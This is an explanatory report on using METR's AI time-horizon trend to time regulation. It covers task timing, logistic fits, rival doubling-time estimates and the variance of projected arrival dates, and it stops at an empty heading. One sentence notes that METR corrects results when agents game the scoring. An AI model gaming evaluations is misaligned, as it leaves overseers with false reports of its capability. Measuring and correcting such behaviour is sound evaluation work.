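# Timing AI regulation when capability trends are uncertain

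## What is a capability trend, and why would a regulator want a date from it?

A capability trend is a record of how successive AI systems perform on the same kind of test, together with the line that researchers draw through the results to estimate how fast the systems are improving. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, doubling in about the same number of months each time. Policymakers care about the line because, if the growth continues, they can extend it to estimate the date when an AI system will be able to complete a single task that would take a person a month or a year. A government that wants a rule in force by then can plan backwards from that date. But published estimates of the doubling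 time run from about 3.6 months to about 7, and the date changes greatly depending on which estimate is used.

### Timing the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks require a single decision, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, and take a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours and involves rewriting parts of the program for a graphics processor so that it runs thirty times faster.

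Kwa and colleagues measured task lengths by timing professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They recorded the professionals' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, found by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

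These timings are the least certain part of the measurement. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. A March note on modelling choices by METR (2026) put 80% of individual human timings within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Timings also depend on who does the task. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, and possibly takes someone who knows the project much less.

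### From passes and failures to a time horizon

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is an AI model plus the software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each agent tries each task several times (about eight in the original paper, six in METR's later practice), and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at human level. On the eight-hour research engineering tasks, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the agent gamed the scoring, and correct the results.

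Agents usually pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, with a gradual slide in between. Researchers describe the slide with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and the researchers fit h and β separately for each AI system, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. So h is the system's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The predicted chance is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones, and β determines how steeply it changes.

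A **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon at any success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β equal to 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured almost exactly that ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and around 15 minutes at 80%.

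A system with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

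### What a time horizon does not measure

A system's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how many hours they take people, not by how long the system runs. A system with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily work unattended for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. Readers have taken the chart as a forecast of mass job losses or an AI takeover, but The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that it measures neither. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a scoring rule that a computer can apply, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that nobody can score automatically. The horizon also varies by subject. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported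 horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. METR also warned against delegating every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

Critics focus most on the gap between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's own recent work also suggests a gap, though less dramatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, and its staff found none of the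 designs useful. The newest models still reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So a regulator worried about coding ability can read the horizon fairly directly, but one worried about AI taking over research has to allow for the part of research that automatic scoring misses.

Even for software tasks, the figure for any one system is rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the suite contained few tasks that were too hard for the model.

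### The doubling time

To find the trend, researchers plot each leading system's time horizon against its release date. They use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The slope gives the **doubling time**, which is the number of months the best AI systems' time horizon takes to double. If the horizon grows by a factor of four in 14 months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is seven months.

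Kwa and colleagues fitted log(horizon) = a + b × release date by ordinary linear regression, which gives a doubling time of log 2 divided by b. For systems released from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about a fifth as long, but the doubling time was 213 days.

The slope of a capability trend is more reliable than any single point on it. If a test suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every system's time horizon comes out too long by about the same factor, which raises the line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing the human timings. Systematic errors in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time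 changed by less than 10% in every variation. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (foxphilip) concludes that policymakers should watch the slope more than the current point. That is sensible advice for judging the pace of change, but setting a date also requires an accurate starting level, because an error of a factor of two in that level shifts the date by a whole doubling time.

Some errors do change the slope of the trend line. Most of the longest tasks lack human timings, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the measured growth of the newest systems in particular. Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks hardly got harder for AI as their human time rose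 from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. How fast AI progressed through one range of task lengths is therefore weaker evidence of how fast it will progress through the next than a straight trend line suggests.

### Why a regulator wants a date

Some rules are of little use unless they are in force before AI systems gain a certain ability. Automated AI research is the most pressing example. AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers may speed up the development of their successors, leaving less time to respond to whatever follows.

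AI companies have begun to tie their own duties to such levels of ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments, has a provision that applies when overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing said it "may imminently meet" that level. Cotra thinks the company has already passed it. That judgment rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarise the result as progress at about twice the historical rate, with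 anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising.

A company can respond when one of its models reaches a given level of ability, but a government usually needs months or years of notice, because it must first draft the rule, consult on it, pass it and hire people to enforce it. To predict when models will reach that level, it needs an estimate of how fast they are improving.

Expert forecasts can supply a date, but they shift. In August 2026 the most bullish member of Lifland's group gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November the whole group expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A legislature that had planned around the earlier forecast would have had over a year less to prepare than it expected. If the date comes from extending a measured trend, anyone can inspect the inputs and redo the calculation, though the result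 can still be imprecise. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend in 2025, it reached tasks of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

### An illustrative case

Suppose that in December 2026 the best AI system has a time horizon of 64 hours at a 50% success rate, and a government decides that a rule on automated AI research must be in force before the best system reaches 2,048 hours. These numbers are illustrative. The starting level, from which the government extends the trend, is 64 hours, and the capability threshold, at which it judges the rule to be needed, is 2,048 hours. Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours to a month, so 2,048 hours is about a year of one person's work.

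Getting from one to the other takes exactly five doublings: 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048.

A real government would have trouble with both ends of that sequence. At the lower end, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its January 2026 suite. It has since added longer tasks, but the problem remains, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the growing difficulty of measurement. At the upper end, no existing test can confirm the ability that the 2,048-hour figure represents. People seldom spend a year on one task alone, and year-long projects involve colleagues and managers, while METR's tasks are self-contained. It is therefore unclear whether a system with a one-year horizon could do such a project unaided or only with the feedback an employee would get.

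Even if everyone accepts both numbers, the government still doesn't know how long the five doublings will take. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, while the original trend from Kwa and colleagues has a doubling time of about 7 months. The government has 18 months to get its rule into force at the faster rate and about 35 months at the slower one.

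## How much do estimates of the doubling time differ, and why?

The 18-month and 35-month figures both rest on METR's measurements. METR published a doubling time of seven months in March 2025, intermediate figures in January 2026, and one of 3.6 months in November 2026. Most of the gap between these estimates probably reflects a real speed-up in AI progress that began around 2024. The rest comes from noise and from choices about which tasks and systems to include.

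### METR's estimates in order

The March 2025 estimate of 212 days covers systems released from 2019 to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues noted at the time that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, their faster estimate was one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 of its 33 systems. It skipped systems that companies had withdrawn and those too far behind the best to affect the trend. It kept the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a lot of new software to run. The doubling times were as follows, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

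| Systems released | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Over the whole period, the two task suites give almost the same doubling time. METR rounds the result of 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. For systems since 2023, the two estimates differ by more than a month, because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older systems and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%.

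On the old suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or 5.7 doublings. On the new suite, it grew from 3.5 minutes to 320 over the same 32 months, or 6.5 doublings. These differences between the suites hardly change the slope of a trend line that starts in 2019, because that line spans many more doublings.

METR also switched to different testing software in January, but that accounts for little of the change. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 116 minutes on the new tasks with the old software and 119 with the new. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, which arose because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The 131-day figure falls inside the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days, but that is weak reassurance because the interval describes what might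 happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks.

The November 2026 estimate from Kinniment and colleagues uses both the 228-task suite and a newer one, Time Horizon 2. The newer suite adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. The estimated doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), almost the same as the old suite gave for systems since 2024.

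METR's January estimate of 89 days, or 2.9 months, is shorter than 3.6 months. But it had no uncertainty interval, and it came from a suite that was already running short of tasks the best systems couldn't do. The November figure is the better basis for the fast end of the range.

Press reports add to the confusion. Newsroom America's account of the November update gives the doubling time of METR's original plot as four months, but METR's headline estimate in March 2025 was seven months. Four months is closer to METR's later result for systems since 2023.

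### Sampling error

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. Researchers randomly sample the groups of similar tasks, the tasks in each group and the attempts at each task, allowing the same item to come up more than once. They refit every horizon and the trend line, record the doubling time, and repeat the process many times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of these doubling times. It shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had written other tasks of the same kind.

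For systems since 2023 on the new suite, the interval for the doubling time runs from 3.5 to 5.3 months. In the illustrative case, where the government has to allow for five doublings, that puts the arrival date 18 to 26 months away. This range does not include uncertainty about the method or the choice of systems.

Estimates from short periods are more sensitive to measurement error. Suppose, for simplicity, that the trend line joins the first system to the last, and that an error doubles the last system's measured horizon. If the line covers 70 months and ten doublings, the error adds an eleventh, and the doubling time falls from 7 months to 6.4. If it covers 18 months and five doublings, the error adds a sixth, and the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 3. A regression through all the points reduces the effect of any single one, but estimates from short periods are still more sensitive.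 Recent estimates also depend on the systems with the least certain horizons.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 3.6-month and 7-month estimates, because their intervals don't overlap. The interval for systems since 2023 ends at 5.3 months, and the interval around the March 2025 estimate starts at 5.6 months.

### Errors in the human timings

These intervals leave out uncertainty about how long each task takes humans, because METR's calculation treats those times as exactly known. Nguyen and Fithian, who refit METR's data, report that about four people typically attempted each task, and that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

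On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that accounts for uncertainty in the human completion times when estimating the horizons and the trend. It allows for tasks with few attempts, tasks that no one completed, and failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who fail are often those who would have taken longest. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, or at most about three weeks on a doubling time of seven months.

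The algebra shows why an error common to every horizon leaves the doubling time alone. If the true horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is h₀ × 2^(t/d). Suppose every measured horizon is too long by a factor c. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂ c + log₂ h₀ + t/d

The error appears only in the first term, which doesn't change with time, so the slope is still 1/d.

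The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies the same reasoning to a much larger error. It argues that METR's horizons at an 80% success rate are about ten times too long, but that correcting them would move forecast dates by no more than about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, but 23 months if the doubling time is seven months.

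An error that grows with task length distorts the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger testers, which the public data can't rule out. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than an ordinary professional would need, while the times for easy tasks would be about right. The newest systems, which complete the hard tasks, would get horizons that are too short, and AI would be improving faster than the trend line shows.

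Suppose the one-minute tasks are timed correctly, but tasks recorded as eight hours would take an ordinary professional 16. Growth from one minute to a recorded eight hours then looks like 8.9 doublings when it is actually 9.9, so a measured doubling time of 7 months should be 6.3. The effect is larger over a shorter range of task lengths. If the one-hour tasks are timed correctly and the eight-hour ones are off by the same factor of two, growth between them looks like three doublings instead of four, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be 2.7.

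For most of its longest tasks, METR relies on experts' estimates of how long the work takes, which could cause the opposite error. If the experts guessed too high, the newest systems' horizons are too long and the measured doubling time is too short. Nobody outside METR can yet say which error is larger. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for the error involving stronger testers.

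### The choice of start year

METR's estimates of the doubling time shrink with each later start year, from 197 days to 131 to 89 on the new suite. If AI had improved at a constant rate, the start year would make little difference. Earlier, in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported the same pattern in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimating a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

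The 2024 estimate of 185 days, or about six months, is longer than the three to five months that Kwa and colleagues had suggested for roughly the same period. Only a handful of leading systems come out in a single year, so an estimate for one year can change a lot depending on which systems are chosen as the first and last.

Starting in 2024 has another drawback. The leading systems were then passing through horizons of 2 to 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI and progress comes easily. On METR's new suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or one doubling every 2.6 months.

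Past the easy range, progress was slower but still far faster than the long-run trend. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon grew from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 3.7 months. The easy range may therefore explain why METR's figure of 89 days was so short, but it doesn't explain a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

### Which systems count

METR fits its trend to systems that had the longest time horizon of any system at release. On the old task suite, 17 of the 33 systems qualified, and on the new one, 11 of 14 did. The trend covers only some public systems. METR cautions against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and as of May 2026 it had no horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

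Fitting the line to record-holders also favours measurements that are too high by chance. A system whose horizon is overestimated is more likely to set a record, and the next system, measured accurately, may then fail to beat it and drop out of the calculation. If measurements were equally noisy in every year, this would mostly raise the whole line. But the newest measurements are the noisiest, so chance probably raises the recent end more than the rest and makes growth look faster than it is. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one reader reported that some METR staff thought noise had inflated the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent systems.

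In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested how much the selection of data matters by preparing it in four ways. The first version used only record-setting systems, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth used a version of that score that rises smoothly between records, so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

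### Did progress really speed up?

Epoch AI's researchers wanted to know whether AI progress had accelerated since 2023 or had kept to one steady line. They used four measures:

- METR's horizons at a 50% success rate, on a logarithmic scale
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a system has five attempts to submit working code

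They fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one allowed a bend, and one used separate straight lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem in written steps before they answer) and for all other models. The other five curved upwards.

They judged the curves by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. For METR's horizons, they fitted each curve to the systems released up to January 2024 and compared its predictions with the results over the following months, then added the next system and repeated the process. They chose in advance to use errors over six months as the main score. They also checked whether leaving out any single system would change which curve ranked first.

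The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of the four measures. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is a speed-up of 1.9 times, close to the bottom of that range. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

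WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because systems take the test with no outside tools and few attempts, and recent training has not focused on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The result is weak evidence that progress on the test was steady, but it shows that the speed-up may not extend to everything AI does.

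The three measures that did accelerate all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train systems on them directly. They therefore provide little evidence about work that is hard to check. Many of the same systems also appear in all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. The cause of the acceleration is unclear too, because when reasoning models arrived, companies were also making heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, and letting systems use more computing power to answer each question.

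METR's study of Anthropic points to a further speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates progress there is now twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, which already falls in the faster period. If time horizons had sped up as much, their doubling time would now be under two months.

The November estimate of 3.6 months doesn't show this speedup, but it fits a single line to a longer period, which would blur a change in the last year. The two results might also differ for other reasons. The Anthropic study covers one company, relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index and rests largely on unpublished evidence. It is a reason to watch for a doubling time below 3.6 months, but not enough evidence to replace that figure.

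### Rival estimates or two periods?

The two figures are compatible as descriptions of the past. Seven months is the average doubling time from 2019 to early 2025, and 3.6 months is roughly the doubling time since 2024. METR's January estimate of 196 days for the whole period combines slower and faster stretches, so it describes neither well. METR noticed that the trend was slightly less linear with the new tasks, as one would expect if the pace had changed during the period.

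The two figures conflict when a government uses them to predict the next five doublings. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect the slower pace to return. On this view, the recent speed-up came from companies rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing at the same rate, and progress slows towards a doubling every seven months. The post forecast that the slowdown would begin in 2026 and that the old pace would return fully in 2027.

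The November estimate counts against the first part of that forecast, though a line fitted to a long period would be slow to show a slowdown that began only a few months earlier. The other part can't be tested yet because 2027 has not begun.

The forecasts of Cotra, who now works at METR, illustrate the risk of relying on the long-run pace. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. That measurement was too uncertain to confirm the faster pace, since the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours, barely above January's level. But the November estimate, which adds longer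 tasks, also supports the faster pace. A government planning now should use a doubling time of 3.6 months as its main estimate and seven months as its slow case, and should not average the two.

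## How does an uncertain doubling time become an uncertain date?

The date on which a trend reaches a capability threshold depends on the starting level, the threshold and the doubling time. An error in the doubling time repeats with every remaining doubling, so it shifts the date more the further away the threshold is, while an error in the starting level shifts the date by the same amount at any distance. In the illustrative case, plausible errors in both put the date anywhere from February 2028 to June 2030.

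### The arrival-date formula

Write H₀ for the starting level, H* for the capability threshold and T for the doubling time in months. After t months the best system's time horizon is H₀ × 2^(t/T). The trend reaches the threshold when

H₀ × 2^(t/T) = H*

Dividing both sides by H₀ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives t/T = log₂(H*/H₀), so

t = T × log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left, n. The formula is then t = T × n, and the **arrival date** is today's date plus t months.

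In the illustrative case, H*/H₀ is 32, so n is five. The 18 and 35 months found earlier give arrival dates of June 2028 and November 2029. Each extra month of doubling time delays arrival by five months.

The number of doublings can be fractional. A threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, is 1.4 doublings above 64 hours, and the trend would reach it in 5 to 10 months.

### Adding an error in the starting level

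The 64 hours are uncertain too, mainly because existing tests have few tasks long enough to challenge the newest systems. According to METR's March note on modelling choices, the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Projections for the end of 2026 differ by about as much. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) extended METR's trend since 2023 and reached 40 hours around December 2026, while Cotra guessed in March that the best systems would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

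If the true starting level is 128 hours, only four doublings remain. If it is 32 hours, six do.

| Starting level | Doublings left | Doubling time 3.6 months | Doubling time 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hours | 4 | 14 months (February 2028) | 28 months (April 2029) |
| 64 hours | 5 | 18 months (June 2028) | 35 months (November 2029) |
| 32 hours | 6 | 22 months (October 2028) | 42 months (June 2030) |

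The range widens from 17 months to 28. Its two ends are unlikely, since each requires both a doubling time at one end of the published range and a factor-of-two error in the starting level that shifts the date the same way.

### Near thresholds and distant ones

A 2025 example from Kwa and colleagues shows that an error in the doubling time can shift the date much more than an error in the starting horizon. They started from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, a horizon of 167 hours was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. If o1's horizon were half as long, the date would be only 0.6 years later, the time for one more doubling. The first delay is eight times the second because a longer doubling time slows all eight remaining doublings.

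The same reasoning works for errors of any size. Small errors ΔT and Δn change t = T × n by about nΔT + TΔn. Squaring this and averaging over the possible errors gives the variance of the arrival time, which is the square of its standard deviation:

Var(t) ≈ n²Var(T) + T²Var(n)

When many doublings are left, uncertainty in the doubling time dominates, because the first term grows with n² and the second doesn't grow with n.

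The table shows the standard deviation of the arrival date, in months, for four thresholds. It uses a doubling time of 5 months with a standard deviation of 1.3 months, which roughly matches treating 3.6 and 7 months as the 10th and 90th percentiles. For n, it uses a standard deviation of half a doubling, so the estimated starting level is within a factor of two of the truth about 95% of the time.

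| Capability threshold | Doublings left | From the doubling time | From the starting level | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 hours | 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 256 hours | 2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 2,048 hours | 5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 65,536 hours | 10 | 13.0 | 2.5 | 13.2 |

When the threshold is about two doublings away, errors in the starting level and in the doubling time contribute equally to the uncertainty in the date. A government worried about a closer threshold should spend its money on measuring today's systems better. In the illustrative case, with five doublings left, halving the error in the starting level would reduce the combined standard deviation only from 7.0 months to 6.6, while halving the error in the doubling time would reduce it to 4.1.

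The approximation leaves out a small term, Var(T) × Var(n), which adds less than 1% to the variance in the illustrative case. It also gives only the typical size of the error, without showing that errors towards a late date are larger than errors towards an early one because T and n multiply. The middle case is five doublings of 5 months each, or 25 months. If T and n are both at the low end of their ranges, the date comes 11 months earlier, and if both are at the high end, it comes 17 months later.

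### When the two errors move together

The approximation also assumes that an error in the doubling time has nothing to do with an error in the starting level. Without that assumption the formula needs a third term:

Var(t) ≈ n²Var(T) + T²Var(n) + 2nT Cov(T, n)

The covariance, Cov(T, n), is positive when underestimates of the doubling time tend to come with underestimates of the number of doublings left. In the illustrative case, the standard deviation is 7.0 months if the two errors are independent, 8.0 if their correlation is 0.5, and 9.0 if they are perfectly correlated.

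Errors in the fitted line's slope and in its height at the right-hand end are likely to be positively correlated. A straight line fitted to a set of points pivots around their middle, so a line that is too steep is also too high at its right-hand end. Both errors make the estimated arrival date too early.

Changing the test can also shift the projected date. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell. Counting from that model's release, the projected horizon reaches 2,048 hours in 47 months under the old estimates and in 37 months under the new ones. The higher starting horizon accounts for less than one of those ten months, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the rest.

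Correcting for noise in the human timings could have the opposite effect. METR thinks the longest tasks in its suite are probably shorter than their recorded lengths, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. The correction might lower the newest systems' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%. It would hardly change the horizons of systems older than Claude Opus 4.5.

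Suppose the trend line covers five doublings in 18 months, and the threshold is another five doublings away. A correction then lowers only the last system's horizon by 30%, or about half a doubling. If the line joins the first system to the last, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 4.0, and the doublings left rise from 5 to 5.5. The arrival date moves from 18 months away to 22. Correcting the last system's horizon but keeping the old doubling time would give about 20 months.

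### Simulating the date

Simulation avoids the approximation and keeps the link between the two errors. It takes the following steps:

1. Randomly resample the data, as METR does for its intervals, and refit the trend line.
2. Record the doubling time and the present level from that same refit, and put the pair into the formula to get one arrival date.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the dates. The 1,000th is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is roughly the median, and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile.

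Drawing the doubling time from one refit and the level from another would break the link between them and make the range too narrow.

Kwa and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to estimate when AI systems would reach a horizon of 167 hours. They resampled the tasks, the attempts and the AI systems, varied the statistical settings, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor to simulate noise in the human timings. The middle 80% of the dates spanned about two years, centred on late 2029. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in its current version, moves the centre to mid-2029 and keeps the same width. The range of tasks and attempts contributed most of the spread. When Kwa and colleagues used only the 2024–2025 trend, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028.

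A researcher with access only to published ranges can sample from assumed distributions instead. Suppose that, in the illustrative case, the doubling time has 10th and 90th percentiles of 3.6 and 7 months, and the starting level has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of 64 hours. If the errors are independent, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the arrival time are about 17.5 and 36 months. This range is barely wider than the 18 to 35 months from the doubling time alone, as expected with five doublings left. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the range is about 17 to 38 months.

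A simulated range of dates reflects only what the researcher allows to vary. Malo and colleagues resampled the AI systems 10,000 times and took the 5th to 95th percentiles. With the trend since 2023, the horizon reaches 167 hours in September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. With the trend since 2019, it reaches 167 hours in November 2028, nine months after the end of that range. The choice of trend therefore matters more than the uncertainty that the simulation measured. The ranges also leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which Kwa and colleagues had found to be the largest source.

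Malo and colleagues also tested how an earlier forecast would have done. They fitted a trend only to leading systems released before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, and compared it with the eight leading systems that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median system's was 3.6 times as long. That is about 1.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at a doubling time of seven months. If the errors had been random, about half of the eight would have fallen below the trend line. The pace had changed, and resampling data from before the change can't account for it.

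### The trend line and the next system

These simulated dates mark when the trend line crosses the capability threshold, but the rule applies to actual systems, which come out every few months and land above or below the line. An interval for the line covers uncertainty about the average path. An interval for the next system must also account for how far that system might land from the path, so it is always wider.

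Claude Opus 4.6 shows how large that distance can be. Cotra points out that it came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. In that time, a trend line starting at five hours would have reached 6.4 hours with a doubling time of seven months, or 8.1 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Opus 4.6 was about two months ahead of even the faster line.

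Some of that lead may have been measurement error, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. But a government has the same problem either way. A system half a doubling above the trend line crosses the threshold half a doubling time early, which is about two months at the fast rate and three and a half months at the slow one.

Over a longer period, it matters whether such departures from the line persist. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) compares two models of cost trends in many technologies. In the first, each observation scatters around a fixed line, so an unusually good year has no effect on the next. In the second, a random walk with drift, each year's progress starts from where the last year ended, so shocks accumulate and forecast errors grow with the length of the forecast, even if the researcher knows the average rate of improvement perfectly. The paper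 argues that the random walk is the better model.

If AI progress followed a random walk, a breakthrough like the one behind reasoning models would raise its path permanently. Suppose each quarter adds an independent shock with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of quarters, so after eight quarters it is 0.85 doublings, or about four months at a doubling time of 5 months. Combining this with the 7.0 months from the earlier table, by taking the square root of the sum of squares, gives about 8.2 months. If the shocks didn't last, they would contribute only 1.5 months, and the total would be about 7.2.

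For a threshold two years away, uncertainty about the pace of progress outweighs the random variation between systems, but the date of a threshold only a few months away depends mostly on the next one or two systems.

### A distribution for the illustrative case

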